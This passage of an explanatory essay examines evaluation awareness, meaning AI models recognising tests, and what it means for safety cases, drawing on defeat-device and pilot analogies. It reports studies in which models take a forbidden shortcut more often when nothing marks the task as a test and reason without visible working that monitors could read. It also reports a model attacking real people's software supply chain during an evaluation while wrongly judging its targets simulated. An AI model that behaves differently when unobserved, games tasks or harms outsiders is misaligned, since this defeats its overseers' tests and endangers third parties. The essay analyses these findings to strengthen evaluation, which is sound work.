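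A developer has to decide whether to release a model before most of those systems exist. The car industry has a procedure for a milder version of this problem. Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a chip before any carmaker has chosen it, if the supplier writes down its assumptions about the future vehicle and the carmaker later checks them. This works because the supplier knows what the chip does. A model's developer could write down assumptions too, but customers might use the model for things the developer never considered, and some won't check the assumptions.

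Inability arguments are attractive because if a model can't cause a certain harm in any system, its developer doesn't need to know which system it will end up in. The whole-system view is convincing for a company that puts a model into a car or a tender office, but the model's developer can't fully answer whether the model will be safe in systems it doesn't know about. The answer it can give depends on tests of the model's abilities.

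### When a model treats the situation as a test

Every argument from testing assumes that the system will behave in service as it did in the test. Researchers call a model "evaluation-aware" when its output or internal activity represents the situation as a test, whether or not the model is conscious.

AISI examines leading models before their release. In December, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people keep track of AI agents are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

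The 96% measures only how often the question came up in that one test, not how often the model concluded that the answer was yes or how often it then acted differently. An ambulance crew might wonder whether a call is a drill and still drive just as fast. There is also no comparable figure for ordinary use, where the question might come up often too.

A low percentage wouldn't have settled the matter, though. 凤凰网科技 also reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in AISI's tests had managed only six-minute problems. If a model can do that much reasoning without writing it down, then its not mentioning a test in writing is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised one.

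Anthropic tried to measure something closer to the effect of evaluation awareness on behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed the behavioural audit transcripts, and a judge scored whether treating the situation as a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for the older Opus 5. But Cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much.

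*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measures the effect in a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). If the 34% is closer to what happens in real use, a test labelled as a test would understate the rate of cheating almost fivefold. The work took a couple of days and used a single artificial task for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative.

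OpenAI's evidence suggests the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six performed worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose shifted performance substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. This looks more like misunderstanding the test than deception.

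In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A model's stated belief that it is in a test is therefore not a reliable explanation of what it does, and Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

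Newer models behaved better, but nobody has established why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and AISI over whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the evaluation. Both explanations predict the same test results, but they predict different behaviour once the models are deployed.

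These mixed findings are worse for a safety case than a consistent bias would be. Evaluators could treat a test result as the best case and add a margin if models always behaved better under test, and a good result would be conservative if they always behaved worse. Instead, a result may be too optimistic for one model and task and too pessimistic for another. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

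### Defeat devices and pilots on a check flight

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software used signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. It ran the full emissions controls during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Evaluation awareness threatens the same inference from behaviour in a test to behaviour in use, so engineering has already faced the problem of a product that passes a test because it detects it.

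A defeat device is only a partial counterpart to a language model's sensitivity to tests, though. People at the company intended the deception, so investigators could look for a motive, documents and the lines of code that did the switching. Nobody needs to have intended a language model's sensitivity to tests, and no line of code contains it. The sensitivity can also make results look worse, whereas the device only made them look better.

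A closer mechanical analogue is an engine controller that tunes itself by feedback on the official test cycle. If it adjusts its settings to minimize emissions over that cycle, the engine may run clean at the speeds in the cycle and dirty at others. Any adaptive system that developers tune on the test can become this kind of unintended defeat device, with or without a neural network. A good remedy is to drive the car on a route that was not used for tuning.

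People under examination resemble language models in other ways. A pilot knows when an examiner is in the cockpit, may fly more carefully as a result, and recognises even an unfamiliar examination as one. Airlines manage this partly by also analysing recordings from ordinary flights. A check flight is also mainly a test of ability, so the examiner wants to see the pilot's best behaviour. People can underperform deliberately too, though CMS suggests that this isn't typical of humans. Some golfers play badly to protect a favourable handicap, and doctors who assess disability claims have to consider whether a patient is exaggerating.

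So human operators, like models that can tell when they are being tested, may behave differently in a test than in normal use, but this similarity offers little reassurance about models. Examiners have long experience of how people behave when nobody is watching, but no such experience with a model released last month. A bad pilot is also only one person, whereas every copy of a model has the same weights, so if a model behaves worse when nothing suggests a test, thousands of copies may do so at once.

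The adaptive controllers, fuel gauges and detectors do not need this comparison with people. Testing the self-tuning engine controller on a new route exposes its adaptation to the old one, because it has adapted to particular speeds and has no representation of tests in general. A language model can recognise an evaluation it has never seen from an implausible name or an oddly convenient file, so a new test may not reveal how it behaves in real use. Its safety case therefore needs evidence that the model behaves the same whether or not it takes the situation for a test. Comparisons with real use, like Hsu and Arnesen's, can supply some of that evidence for common situations, but there is no record of real use for a catastrophic act that no model has yet committed.
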